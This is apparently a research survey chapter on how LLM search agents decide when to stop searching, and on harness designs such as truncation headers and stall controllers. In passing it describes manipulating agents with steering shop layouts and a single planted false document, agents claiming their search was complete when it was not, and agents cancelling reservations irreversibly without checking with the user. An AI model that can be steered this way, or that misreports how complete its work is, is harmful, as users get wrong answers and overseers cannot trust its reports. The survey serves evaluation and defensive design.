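Even an agent that can't judge how much evidence is missing has to stop at some point. It might stop because of the evidence, once it has enough or a source proves useless, or because it has taken a certain number of steps or is close to a deadline. These triggers are hard to tell apart in an ordinary run because the agent collects evidence as it takes more steps and gets closer to the deadline. Researchers can separate them by changing one and holding the others fixed.

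### Answering before the evidence is good

Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, introduced SeekBench, a benchmark that assesses each step of a search instead of only the final answer. After each search, a judge decides whether the results are clear, meaning unambiguous, and whether they are sufficient, meaning they contain enough information for the query. The evidence state is

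E = C + Q,

where C is 1 if the results are clear and Q is 1 if they are sufficient. Evidence is poor when E is 0, partial when E is 1 and good when E is 2. An ideal agent would answer if and only if its evidence is good.

Three experts developed the scheme by labelling 190 runs, and GPT-4.1-mini then labelled 28,493 runs on seven sets of factual questions. The agents were the small model Qwen2.5-7B, the same model with worked examples in its prompt, and four search agents trained with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model practises a task and rewards strengthen the behaviour that led to success.

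| Agent | Answered without ever reaching good evidence | Reached good evidence but gave no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.1% | 3.0% |
| Base model with examples | 51.1% | 2.4% |
| Trained agents, combined | 35.3% | 8.5% |
| ASearcher | 34.3% | 4.4% |
| ReSearch | 40.6% | 4.7% |
| DeepResearcher | 46.1% | 4.8% |
| Search-R1 | 22.6% | 18.7% |

All four trained agents answered prematurely less often than the base model. Most of the increase in missing answers came from Search-R1, which answered on only 8.5% of turns with good evidence, compared with 19–21% for ASearcher and DeepResearcher. The trained agents were less likely than the base model to answer in every evidence state, so part of their improvement came from answering less often overall. A combined measure of how far agents departed from the ideal rule fell only from 0.329 to 0.309.

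The evidence state predicts accuracy. Trained agents were right 31.6% of the time when they answered with good evidence and 8.4% when they answered without support. But the judge compared the results with the agent's latest query, not the user's question. If a question needs two facts, a clear result for the first counts as good evidence even though the second is missing. This may explain why most answers based on good evidence were wrong, and it suggests that the table undercounts premature answers.

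The agents also over-searched in some runs. When a ReSearch agent was asked to name the winner of the first *Celebrity Big Brother*, it retrieved a page stating that Jack Dee had won. But it then wrote that it still had to find the winner, and searched again before giving the right answer.

An appendix to the SeekBench paper reports that trained agents answered overconfidently in 76.5% of runs before reaching good evidence, a much higher figure that is easy to confuse with the 35.3%. It comes from a timing analysis that plots how many runs have ended in an answer by each turn, separately for runs with and without good evidence. Shao and colleagues don't state which runs the 76.5% is a share of. If it is a share of only the runs that never reached good evidence, and these made up 46% of the total, the two figures would be consistent, since 0.765 × 0.46 = 0.35. The paper doesn't report that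 46%, so this is a guess. The 35.3% is safer to quote because its definition is clear.

### Incomplete lists and padded lists

An agent asked for a complete list can make either kind of stopping error. If it stops early, it leaves items out, and if it doesn't recognise that the list is finished, it may add items that don't belong. Gupta and colleagues looked for both errors in the 900 tasks of DeepSearchQA, many of which ask for a complete list. The second column of the table is 100% minus the sum of their other three categories.

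| Agent | Exactly right | Incomplete | Complete, with wrong items added | Nothing right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research Agent | 66% | 14% | 10% | 10% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 65% | 13% | 8% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 57% | 21% | 10% | 13% |
| o3 Deep Research | 44% | 24% | 12% | 20% |
| o4 Mini Deep Research | 40% | 28% | 8% | 24% |

These agents left items out more often than they added extra items to a complete list. The scores date from January 2026 and don't cover the current leading models, so they are better evidence about the pattern of errors than about today's error rates.

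They also don't show why a list was incomplete. Gupta and colleagues scored only the final answers, and an agent can miss an item by misreading a page as well as by stopping early. Their failure analysis gives examples but no counts. In one, GPT-5 Pro found a spreadsheet that supposedly contained all the airport data it needed, reported that it couldn't open Excel files, and stopped. The Gemini agent also found the spreadsheet but tried other sources and got part of the answer. Another example, which the paper classes as a stopping failure, looks more like a filtering mistake, because GPT-5 Pro found the right list of botanists but didn't remove those who had held a certain professorship.

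*DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva et al., 2026) provides more direct evidence because it examines what agents did during each run. Seven agents were each given a software project and a reason its user documentation might need changing, such as a new feature. In 30.1% of 1,267 submissions, the agent edited the first plausible page and left other affected pages out of date. In 33.1%, it missed decisive evidence and relied on a plausible assumption instead. All the pages were in a folder the agent could search.

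### Shopping agents that stop on the first page

*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in simulated online shops. In each task, the agent has to buy one product, and exactly one meets all the buyer's requirements and preferences. Each shop has two versions with the same products at the same prices. One is neutral, and the other steers buyers towards randomly chosen products other than the best one, using common practices such as sponsored slots, favourable rankings and prices that at first omit part of the cost. Agents from five model families bought the best product in 78.6% of runs in the neutral shops and 17.3% of runs in the shops that steered them.

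Li and colleagues read 200 transcripts to find out why agents stop searching. Agents in failed runs had often compared only a few products. But agents frequently said they had searched enough in both failed and successful runs, so these statements were a poor guide to whether they had. This fits the poor completeness estimates in SeekerGym.

In the largest shop, each search returned 2,112 products on 88 pages, and the best one was never on the first page. GPT-5.6 Sol, with high reasoning effort, bought the best product in 90% of runs of the neutral version. In all 50 runs of the steered version, it stopped on the first page and bought a product that met the firm requirements but wasn't the best.

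The request and the products were identical in the two versions, so the difference came from how the shop presented them. No run in the study reached the 250-step limit, and a deadline doesn't explain the difference either. Because all the steering practices were active at once, the experiment can't show which one made the agent stop.

A smaller experiment isolated the effect of prominence by moving one inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top of the results. The agent looked at the product in 45 of 60 runs before the move and in all 60 after it, while purchases rose from 0 to 48. Because the agent had usually seen and rejected the product before the move, the slot must also have affected its judgment or made it less willing to look for something better.

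Li and colleagues also changed the harness. Before browsing, the agent had to write down the buyer's requirements, which stayed fixed. Before buying, it could call a verification tool that prompted it to show, from evidence in the shop, that its search was complete and that no missing fact could change the choice. With both changes, success in the large steered shop rose from 0% to 80%. The verification tool alone achieved 67% and the written requirements alone 7%, although each figure comes from only 15 runs. Similar advice in the prompt achieved 13%, even though agents searched for nearly as long. Agents with the tool often searched more widely before they called it, so having to justify stopping seems to have delayed it.

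### How one false document shortens a search

An agent may also stop because it has found a direct answer, even if it is false. *DRNOISE* (2026) tests this with 100 questions that require combining several records. One asks which supplier held a current safety certificate on a certain date and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. Two separate sets of records lead to the correct supplier, but no single document names it. *DRNOISE* then adds one ordinary-looking article that names a different supplier, with everything else unchanged.

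With the article added, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 82% to 16%. It made 4.5 searches on average instead of 7.1, and it retrieved a complete set of records for 16 questions instead of 45. In every run with a false document, it retrieved that document and at least one truthful record.

Shorter searches are probably not the whole explanation. In the analysed run without the false documents, GPT-5.4 answered 81 questions correctly although it had a complete set of records for only 45, so it often answered correctly without one. In one of three failed runs that the researchers examined closely, the agent stopped before the records could settle the question. In the other two, the agent repeated the false claim although the records already contradicted it. When the agent received all the relevant records at once, along with the false document, it answered 91 of 100 questions correctly.

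A general instruction to verify evidence raised the number of correct answers only from 12 to 28 out of 100. Two instructions that distinguished summaries from the underlying records raised it to 67 and 64. Both addressed the kind of false document used in the test, so they may be less effective against other misleading sources.

*DRNOISE* also includes a mathematical model of early stopping. Suppose an agent has found a false claim, and refuting it takes m stages of further evidence. Each search completes one stage, but before each search there is a probability s that the agent stops and repeats the claim. The agent completes all m stages with probability (1 − s)^m, so it fails with probability

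1 − (1 − s)^m.

If s is 0.1 and m is 5, this is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. An agent that always answers correctly once it has the refutation would still fail on about two questions in five. A larger search budget wouldn't help, because the agent stops before using up the budget it has. To reduce failures to 5%, the probability of stopping at each stage would have to fall to about 1%.

The agent is more likely to fail if some searches bring no progress. If each search completes a stage with probability p, the agent completes a stage before stopping with probability (1 − s)p / [s + (1 − s)p]. When p is 0.5 and s is 0.1, this probability is 0.82, and the chance of failing to complete all five stages rises to 63%, even with an unlimited budget.

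In the model, a competent agent can fail often just by stopping early. This doesn't show that GPT-5.4 failed for that reason, because the researchers didn't estimate s or m for any real agent. The model also assumes that the chance of stopping stays the same however much evidence the agent has collected.

### Agents that keep searching a useless source

Agents also keep searching when they have good reason to stop. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang and colleagues gave seven agents two-step factual questions and a search tool that the researchers could break. When broken, the tool returned paragraphs that belonged to other questions. Depending on the run, it worked throughout, failed throughout, recovered after one, two or three failures, or began to fail from the third result. The agent could take up to eight actions, including its final answer.

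When the researchers asked for a judgment on a copy of the conversation, the models called the broken tool's results useless 97–100% of the time, but they rarely acted on that judgment. After five useless results in a row, Qwen3-8B answered only 1 of 292 questions, the larger Qwen3-32B answered 19 of 284, and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 1 of 284. Haiku got 114 of the 284 questions (40%) right when the harness made it answer at that point.

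The smaller models were right 15–17% of the time when they had to answer after five useless results, and at most 7% of the time when they carried on. A chance that the tool would recover could have justified continuing, but the models' own estimates didn't explain their behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its estimates favoured answering.

### Comparing runs at the same step

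To find out what the stops depended on, Zhang and colleagues used a time-matched contrast, which compares runs in which the agent has received the same number of results. In one group, the agent has judged every result useless. In the other, it has judged the latest result useless but an earlier one useful. The contrast is

Δ = P(answer | all results useless) − P(answer | latest useless, an earlier one useful).

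They averaged this over decisions made after three to six results and left out the last permitted action. If useless results make an agent give up on a source, it should answer more often in the first group, so Δ should be positive. If the agent stops at a fixed step or waits for the deadline, it should answer equally often in both groups, so Δ should be zero.

A simulated agent that always answers at its sixth action ignores the evidence, and its time-matched contrast is zero. But it scores 0.50 on a simpler test that compares how often agents answer after four or five failures with how often they answer after one or two.

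The table gives Δ in percentage points for the four open models, first with the basic prompt and then with different kinds of help.

| Model | Basic prompt | Permission to answer from memory | Stated budget | Stated stopping rule | Running count of useless results | Enforced rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −11 | −16 | −18 | −31 | −24 | +33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −2 | −19 | −10 | +9 | −14 | +37 |
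| Qwen3-8B | −6 | −32 | −20 | −18 | −15 | +33 |
| Qwen3-32B | −7 | +1 | 0 | +8 | not tested | +33 |

An agent with an earlier useful result has something to base an answer on, so a negative figure isn't necessarily a sign of bad judgment. The researchers therefore also estimated the effect of each extra useless result while allowing for earlier useful ones. With the basic prompt, an extra useless result lowered the smaller models' chance of answering by 1 or 2 percentage points. Under the enforced rule, it raised the chance by 15 to 17 points.

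They fixed 19 predictions in advance, then repeated the main tests on 300 new questions, and all 19 predictions were correct. The pattern also held in a harder test, where the broken tool returned paragraphs on the right topic. The open models called these paragraphs useless 84–97% of the time, but after five such judgments they answered only 2–23% of the questions.

### What telling the agent more changes

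The basic prompt left out the eight-action limit and the rule that unanswered questions counted as wrong. An agent might reasonably have assumed that more searching could do no harm, so Zhang and colleagues added the missing information one piece at a time.

Allowing models to answer from memory hardly changed how well Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B did. Qwen3-8B stopped earlier, but it did so regardless of the evidence. When the tool would have recovered after three failures, Qwen3-8B answered 55% of the questions before it had received any real result.

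Telling the smaller models their action limit, with a countdown, made them wait for the deadline. When the tool failed throughout, they gave 51–79% of their answers on the last permitted action. When the researchers doubled the limit, the typical answer moved from the eighth action to the sixteenth, and the agents made about twice as many calls to the broken tool with no more success. Qwen3-32B depended less on the deadline. It usually answered around the sixth action, and doubling the limit delayed it by one action, but its Δ of zero suggests that it was responding to time instead of evidence.

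Telling agents to answer after five useless results in a row only partly worked. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes followed the rule, while the other two models often answered early regardless of how they had judged the results. Keeping count for the agents didn't help the three smaller models follow the evidence, so losing count can't have been the main problem.

Turning on its reasoning mode made Qwen3-32B stop searching too readily. When the tool failed throughout, the model answered from memory on 97% of questions with the mode on and 11% with it off. Even when the tool would have recovered after two failures, the model answered 47% of the questions before seeing any real result.

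The researchers also offered a second, slower search tool that worked. When the main tool failed throughout, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B sensibly switched to the slower one after the first useless result. By the fourth action, Llama-3.1-8B had switched on only 17% of questions and Qwen2.5-7B on 49%. No model became clearly more likely to switch as useless results accumulated, whereas a forager should become more likely to leave a patch the longer it finds nothing there.

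### Enforcing the rule

Finally, Zhang and colleagues took the decision away from the agent. The harness collected the same judgments during the run and, after five "useless" ones in a row, removed the search actions so the agent could only answer. A positive Δ is built into this design, so the share of correct answers is more informative. The table gives this share, averaged over the six patterns of tool failure.

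| Model | Basic prompt | Stated budget | Enforced rule | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19% | 33% | 24% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26% | 31% | 33% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45% | 46% | 47% | 48% |
| Qwen3-32B | 51% | 58% | 57% | 58% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50% | not tested | 60% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (100 questions) | 63% | not tested | 65% | not tested |

The enforced rule improved on the basic prompt for every model, although the gain for Sonnet 5 wasn't statistically significant. Telling agents their budget worked about as well for most models and much better for Qwen2.5-7B, which tended to answer too early. A success score alone therefore can't show whether an agent stops because of the evidence or because of the deadline, but changing the deadline can. With sixteen actions instead of eight, agents under the enforced rule still typically answered at the same step and made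 almost no extra calls.

The benefit also depends on what the agent can answer without the tool. In a second task, agents judged whether claims were true or false, so a guess was right half the time. The enforced rule raised success on this task by 13 to 20 percentage points, compared with 3 to 6 points for the same three small models on the original questions.

Asking for a judgment after every result adds three to five short model calls per question. The harness can avoid most of this extra computation when agents already write their judgments down. A simple program that looked for phrases saying, for example, that a result didn't help achieved nearly the same success for three of the four open models. It failed for Qwen2.5-7B, which rarely wrote a judgment. Another simple program, which marked a result as useless if it shared few words with the question, also did about as well as the models'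 own judgments. That may be because most of the failed results were plainly irrelevant.

The threshold of five failures suits sources that recover quickly or not at all. When the tool recovered only after five failures, the rule took effect just before the tool recovered and lowered success by 21 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 14 for Qwen3-32B. Anyone using such a rule would need to know how their own tools usually fail.

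### The partial exception

Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model whose stopping partly followed the evidence without help. When the tool failed throughout, Sonnet 5 answered 69 of 100 questions before its actions ran out. The researchers hadn't saved most of its judgments, so they compared runs where the tool failed from the start with runs where it failed from the third result. At the same step, Sonnet 5 answered 12 percentage points more often when the tool had never worked (95% interval 5 to 18). For Claude Haiku 4.5, the difference was −2 points.

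Sonnet 5 still wasted many searches. On the 65 questions where the enforced rule took effect, it ran out of actions in 29 of the runs without the rule. When a tool was permanently broken, the rule raised the model's success rate from 40% to 51%. This comparison of steps was exploratory and covered only 100 questions, so it is weak evidence that newer models have learned when to give up on a source.

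### Why agents make both errors

The agents that stopped early usually had something they could submit. The shopping agents had a product that met the firm requirements, the documentation agents had a plausible page, and GPT-5.4 had a document that answered the question directly. Zhang and colleagues' agents, whose tool had never worked, had nothing except their own memory, and most of them kept searching. One explanation for both errors is that agents keep searching until they have something that looks like an answer.

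*DRNOISE* comes closest to testing this explanation, because adding one false answer shortened the search even though all the true evidence was still available. Zhang and colleagues' results support it only weakly. An earlier useful result raised Qwen2.5-7B's chance of answering by 8 percentage points, but it made almost no difference to Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen3-8B and slightly lowered the chance for Qwen3-32B. Their estimate covers only decisions made after a useless result, so it excludes cases where an agent answered immediately after a useful one.

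The cost of a wrong answer matters too. In most of these tests, a wrong answer and a missing answer both score zero. An agent with no searches left should then always guess, even with the 8.4% chance of being right that trained agents had in SeekBench when they lacked supporting evidence. Suppose instead that a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one costs w. With probability q of being right, answering is worthwhile only if

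q − (1 − q)w > 0, which gives q > w / (1 + w).

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, w is 1 and the agent should answer only if it has a better than 50% chance of being right. Claude Haiku 4.5's forced answers were right 40% of the time, which is below that threshold. It should still have stopped searching after five useless results, but it should have reported that the search tool wasn't working instead of guessing.

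Early stopping also does more harm in some tasks than in others. A shopper who gets an acceptable laptop instead of the best one loses only a little, but a manager who relies on an incomplete list of contracts may miss a cancellation deadline.

The same model can search persistently in some cases and stop early in others. Search-R1 was the most reluctant to answer of the four trained agents in SeekBench. When Zhang and colleagues gave it a permanently broken tool, it searched until its actions ran out on 45% of questions, but on another 27% it answered from memory after one or two searches. More reasoning also had mixed effects. Setting GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning to high raised its success from 52% to 90% in CAVEAT's ordinary steered shop, which had about 70 products per task, but at the same setting the model never got past the first page of the large shop.

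## Tool outputs and external rules that prompt further search

In the experiments with a broken search tool, prompt instructions rarely made an agent's stopping point depend on its evidence, but a rule that the harness enforced after five useless results did. Harness builders can also change the tool's output to show what is missing.

### What an agent can't learn from a silent cut

In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on what better prompts or models can achieve. Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation, and the search tool returns only the first match. If everything the agent is allowed to read is the same whether the system holds one matching reservation or two, the agent is equally likely in both cases to cancel before asking the user anything. Telling the agent to be careful changes both probabilities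 by the same amount, so it produces as many needless questions as useful ones.

The contract agent is in the same position if it can't fetch more records and a database of 250 contracts returns exactly what a database of 100 would. However good the model is, it will stop equally often with either database.

Zhao and colleagues then tested how much an output has to disclose. They wrote 16 requests like the one about the reservation, each naming a record that matched two entries equally well. The requested action was irreversible, so the agent should have checked with the user first. The table shows how often agents acted without checking. The newest models are Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

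| What the search returned | 36 earlier agents | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| First match only | 79% | 93–100% |
| First match, with the limit stated in the tool's description | 84% | 38–81% |
| First match and a note that others may also match | 79% | 3–14% |
| First match, a total of 2 and a field saying there is more | 54% | 0% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% |

When only one record matched and acting was correct, the earlier agents acted in 80% of runs and the newest models in at least 96%.

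The note that "others may also match" made no difference to the earlier agents. It stopped the newest models from acting, but almost as often when only one reservation existed, because the note doesn't show whether there is another, while a total does. When given a total, the newest models opened the second record in every run and then never acted.

Most of the earlier agents could report the total correctly when asked, but they opened the second record in fewer than half of their runs. When they did open it, they rarely acted. One of them, gpt-oss-120b, opened the second record in under 10% of runs at low reasoning effort and in over 90% at high effort.

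These results probably overstate how well the total works as a remedy for incomplete lists, because the only missing record was one call away and a mistake would have been irreversible. Zhao and colleagues also displayed the total and the "more" field together, so the test can't separate their effects.

The placement of a warning affects how well it works. The newest models acted much less often when the warning was in the tool's output than when it was in the tool's description. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) found something similar with records that agents should not have opened, because a rule attached a negative consequence to reading them. For three of the five models, a reminder placed once in the rule prevented a third to a half of the harmful reads, and a reminder on every record prevented most of them, but the reminder on every record made GPT-4o-mini worse.

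Sometimes a tool can resolve an ambiguity itself. Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and zip code to a standard test of customer service agents. When the lookup returned that customer first, earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. With a lookup that asked for the customer's street and returned an account only if the street matched, agents completed about as many tasks as they did without the second customer.

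### Recovery guidance

A notice can also include recovery guidance, which is instructions for obtaining the missing part. In *TurnCost*, Kumar and Pandey also looked at what the coding agents did after each of the 518 truncation notices. Of these notices, 468 included guidance, such as advice to narrow the search with `grep -n`, and the other 50 only announced the cut.

Agents narrowed the query in their next action 76.9% of the time after a notice with guidance, compared with 44.0% after a notice without guidance. Agents ended the run immediately after only one of the 468 guided notices, and none repeated the identical command.

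Kumar and Pandey say only that this suggests guidance helps. With only 50 bare notices, the gap of 33 percentage points has a margin of error of roughly 14 points either way, or more if notices from the same run are related. The notices also weren't assigned at random. They come from two harnesses, OpenHands and SWE-agent, with different tools and wording, so agents may have received bare notices when there was less to narrow.

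The corpus was meant for training other models, and its compilers left out runs that reached the step limit or produced no change to the code. The data would therefore exclude agents that gave up after a truncated output without changing anything, and agents that kept narrowing their query until they ran out of steps. This makes the single ending in 468 weak evidence that guidance prevents premature stops.

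An agent that narrows its query may also fail to recover what was lost, and the logs can't show whether it did. Narrowing suits an agent looking for one error message in a long log. The contract agent would only get another incomplete list unless its narrower queries together covered the whole database, for example with one query for each initial letter.

### Fetching the next page

Agents usually have to request more pages to get a complete list, and they don't always do so. Petrova and colleagues examined the logs of a program that passes results from business software to coding agents and shortens them to fit. Agents could request the rest of a shortened result, but in these logs they never did. The finding did not hold in two other sets of logs that outside teams contributed, so it describes only that system.

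Agents can also page through too much output. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) ran one of the first controlled comparisons of tool outputs for agents. They tested GPT-4 Turbo on 300 programming tasks, changing one part of the interface at a time.

| Interface | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Standard version | 18.0% |
| No special search tool | 15.7% |
| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0% |
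| File viewer showing 30 lines instead of 100 | 14.3% |
| File viewer showing the whole file | 12.7% |
| All earlier outputs kept, instead of the last five | 15.0% |

The standard search tool listed all matches in summary form. If there were more than 50, it returned only a suggestion to write a more specific query. Agents did worse with the version that showed matches one at a time than with no search tool, because they called "next" until they had looked at every match, which used up their budget or context window.

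These older results come from a model far weaker than current ones, and with 300 tasks the difference between 18.0% and 15.7% could easily be chance. They do suggest why agents paged exhaustively here and not at all in Petrova and colleagues' logs. In SWE-agent, "next" was a simple command and the agent had received only one match, so it clearly had more to look at. A shortened list of many items looks more like a finished answer. Page size also determines how many calls a thorough search takes, since reading 250 contracts takes three calls at 100 per page and 250 calls at one per page.

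SWE-agent's file viewer showed, above and below each window, how many lines it had left out, such as "2684 lines below". This feature still looks sensible.

### Published advice on tool design

Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents — with agents*, published in September 2025, recommends some combination of pagination, filtering, range selection and truncation for any tool that can return a lot of text. It advises developers to tell the agent what to do next when a result is truncated, and to replace obscure error codes with specific corrections. It also suggests checking logs for redundant calls, because many of them may mean that the page size is wrong.

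Most of this advice is meant to save context. Anthropic criticises a tool that returns every contact in an address book when the agent needs one, and suggests encouraging "many small and targeted searches" instead of one broad search. This works well for finding one contract but poorly for listing all of them. The guide also describes a "concise" output format that uses about a third of the tokens but omits the identifiers needed for some follow-up calls. If the developer also omits the pagination cursor, the agent may be unable to request the next page.

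*Stratum* (2026), a memory system for coding agents, has a stricter rule, called page safety, that no tool may truncate its output silently. Every response gives the page number, the total number of pages, the number of tokens the agent has left, and a short hint about the content, such as "Page 2/3; create() is on this page". The hint can justify stopping as well as continuing, since an agent looking for the function `create()` can see that it doesn't need page 3.

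### The contract output, rewritten

In the original run, the contract agent received 100 records and nothing else. The same output could begin like this:

```
total_matches: 250
returned: records 1-100, sorted by contract number
has_more: true
next_cursor: c100
not_searched: amendments, contracts archived before 2019
To list every match, call again with next_cursor.
Two more calls will return the remaining 150 records.
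```

The agent can use the total to estimate how many clauses it is still missing, and the sort order to help judge whether that estimate is reasonable. The cursor and the last two lines show that continuing would take two calls. An agent that needs only one sample clause can see from the same lines that it may stop.

The `not_searched` field identifies material that an agent would not find by reading every page of results. If an amendment removed a renewal clause, an agent that had read all 250 records would still wrongly list that contract. None of the experiments above tested such a field, so the case for it rests on reasoning. Someone who knows the database has to write the field and keep it up to date, because an outdated one could give false reassurance.

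These lines should come before the records, because a harness that keeps only the start of a long result would otherwise delete them along with the rows it cuts. If the harness shortens the result further, it has to correct the line identifying which records the model received, which is easier if it removes whole rows. The header takes perhaps 100 tokens, about 1% of what the records take.

A developer who wants to test such a header must know which outputs were too long, so *Harness or Model?* recommends logging every truncation and the original length of every result.

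### Sufficiency conditions written before the search

A header helps only if the agent acts on it. *Don't Stop Early* (Choubey, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system at Salesforce that sets its criteria for finishing before it starts searching. The system first writes an outline of the questions a report must answer, without using search tools, so that whatever is easiest to find doesn't shape the plan. It then checks the outline for gaps and divides it into steps. The agent assigned to each step writes down what it must collect, then searches until it judges that it has collected it all.

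In one example, the step was to collect projections of Japan's elderly population. The conditions required the number of people aged 65 and over and their share of the population in 2020, 2030, 2040 and 2050, along with the change over each decade. They also listed three official sources and required the agent to note any disagreement between them.

Choubey and colleagues tested the system on briefings that prepare salespeople for meetings with ten customers. They scored each briefing by the share of 124 questions it answered well enough to use. The table compares the full system with a version whose agents set no conditions for finishing a step.

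| | With conditions | Without conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered well | 82% | 74% |
| Searches of public sources | 327 | 224 |
| Searches of internal sources | 90 | 64 |
| Time | 47 minutes | 43 minutes |

The conditions therefore improved the answers to about ten of the 124 questions but required 45% more searches. They took only 9% more time because many steps ran in parallel. A version that ran its steps one after another, each with all earlier results in its prompt, took 222 minutes.

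The comparison doesn't show whether the conditions helped by directing the search or just by prolonging it. A version that made 417 searches without any conditions would have helped distinguish the two. The scoring may also favour a system built around checklists, since the score comes from a checklist. Salespeople approved the questions, but with only ten customers and no error margins, the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

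A list written in advance can also leave out what nobody foresaw. The conditions for the Japanese figures ruled out academic papers and news reports, so the agent would have had to ignore an article reporting that one of the official projections contained an error. The system compares its results with the outline during the run and can add steps, but that comparison doesn't cover questions missing from the outline. For the contracts, "record the renewal terms of all 250" is a good condition, but an agent could meet it without learning that some suppliers' terms are in a separate framework agreement.

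### Redirecting or stopping a stalled search

Another approach is to watch the search as it runs. Soudani, Lingg and colleagues (2026), in *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate*, studied seven research agents and found that most made nearly all their progress in the first few searches, then kept retrieving documents they had already seen. They added a controller, a separate model that receives four signals after each search:

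- novelty, the share of the retrieved documents that are new
- coverage, the share of the question's criteria that the evidence satisfies, with half credit for partial satisfaction
- how much the latest query differs from the one before
- how close the latest query is to the user's question, as a guard against drifting off the topic

If a search returns five documents and the agent has already retrieved four of them, novelty is 0.2. The controller, Claude Sonnet 4.5, bases its decisions on the signals and their recent history, without fixed thresholds. It can let the agent continue, use another call to the model to write a very different query, or make the agent answer. The table shows the effect on the 830 questions of BrowseComp-Plus.

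| Agent | Correct answers, without → with controller | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| Tongyi-DR | 37.9% → 47.9% | 77.8 → 33.6 |
| WebWeaver | 47.8% → 51.3% | 75.0 → 50.7 |
| ReAct | 35.7% → 39.1% | 35.3 → 25.4 |
| GLM-4.7 | 32.0% → 34.9% | 50.3 → 36.8 |
| GPT-oss-20b | 23.0% → 26.4% | 28.3 → 27.0 |
| CPM-Explore | 30.5% → 29.7% | 29.6 → 21.7 |
| CPM-Report | 11.7% → 12.0% | 14.4 → 18.2 |

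With the controller, accuracy rose by 3 percentage points and agents made 14 fewer searches, on average. The controller's own calls added about 10% to the time each question took. But CPM-Report, which tended to stop too early, searched more with the controller and found 30.5% of the relevant documents instead of 18.6%.

Several of these agents run on small models, so some of the gain may come from having a stronger model write queries for them. That can't explain all of it, because WebWeaver and ReAct already used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and still improved by about the average amount.

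The controller also ended some searches too soon. On NeuCLIR, a set of complex questions about foreign-language documents, it halved CPM-Explore's searches, and the share of relevant documents that the agent found fell from 52.1% to 42.5%. In one BrowseComp-Plus run, the agent had found the right film, *Lipstick*, and was checking that no other film fitted. The check returned nothing new, so the controller stopped the run, and the agent's final answer did not name the film. Without the controller, the agent had answered correctly after 37 rounds.

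Tests of the coverage signal suggest that a checklist with gaps can itself cause premature stopping, because the agent completes it too soon. The signal helped on BrowseComp-Plus, where the questions state their own criteria. For NeuCLIR and a collection of legal questions, a model had to work out the criteria. Soudani and colleagues report results for four agents with and without the signal on both of these sets. In all eight comparisons, agents with the model-written criteria searched less and found fewer of the relevant documents, though the difference was statistically significant only for Tongyi-DR.

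Novelty, the most informative of the signals, has a different weakness when tools truncate their output. It falls to zero when a source has nothing new, but also when a tool keeps returning the same first page. If the contract agent repeated its query and received the same 100 records, a controller that relied on novelty would end the search, so it would also need the total number of records.

### Deciding how many tools to offer

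A harness can also limit a search before it begins, by choosing which tools to offer the agent. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Are Not Decisions*, start from a list of tools that a model has ranked by how useful they look for the task. The harness then has to decide how far down the list to go. If A is the set of tools it offers, the payoff is

U(A) = 1{A contains every tool the task needs} − λ × (total cost of the tools in A),

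where the first term is 1 or 0 and λ sets how heavily cost counts. Suppose that each tool costs 1, λ is 0.12, and the task needs the top three tools out of seven. Offering three gives 1 − 0.36 = 0.64, and offering all seven gives 1 − 0.84 = 0.16. Offering two gives −0.24, because the agent pays for tools that can't complete the task.

Feng and colleagues trained a small statistical model on past tasks for which the necessary tools were known. At each point in the list of tools, the model compares the payoff of stopping with the best payoff further down. Training gives more weight to mistakes that lose more payoff. On 67 customer service tasks with equal tool costs, the model's average payoff was 0.400, compared with 0.352 for a rule that stopped when the tools offered so far were probably sufficient and 0.277 for offering the same number of tools every time. Always stopping at the best point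 would have averaged 0.513. The result agrees with Weitzman's rule, which also compares stopping with continuing.

A much simpler rule, which offered every tool whose usefulness score passed a threshold, achieved 0.376, and the difference from the trained model could be due to chance. The trained model's advantage was clearer when cost was weighted more heavily. When agents carried out the tasks, the trained model offered them an average of 4.4 of the seven lookup tools, 37% fewer than full access. These agents completed 67% of tasks, compared with 58% when agents had all seven tools. That difference could also be due to chance, and the test was too small to rule out that offering fewer tools lowers the completion rate.

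The saving depends on keeping the necessary tools. When Feng and colleagues removed one, success fell from 67% to 24%. Their method also fixes the set of tools before the agent receives any output, so although it can keep an agent from starting a pointless search, it can't respond to a result showing that 150 records remain.

### When the judge has the same blind spot

In Choubey and colleagues' system, the agent that writes the conditions also judges whether they have been met. Soudani and colleagues use a separate model, but it judges coverage from the documents that the agent retrieved. If a harness has silently cut those documents, neither judge has any evidence of the cut. For example, a contract agent with the condition "review every supplier contract" could read the 100 records it received and honestly report that it had met the condition.

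Adding more reviewers with the same evidence doesn't help catch gaps that leave no trace in it. Suppose 20% of runs stop too early, and a reviewer catches 80% of the gaps that do leave a trace. If every gap leaves a trace, 4% of runs end with an undetected gap. If half of the gaps leave no trace, the figure is 12%, and a second, independent reviewer with the same evidence lowers it only to 10.4%.

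A better check uses information from outside the agent's evidence. For the contracts, an ordinary program could easily compare the number of different records reviewed with the total in the database, and reject any final answer until the two numbers match. That total leaves out contracts that nobody entered in the database, so finding those would still require a separate list, such as the one from the accounts department.

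## Training agents to stop when the evidence suffices

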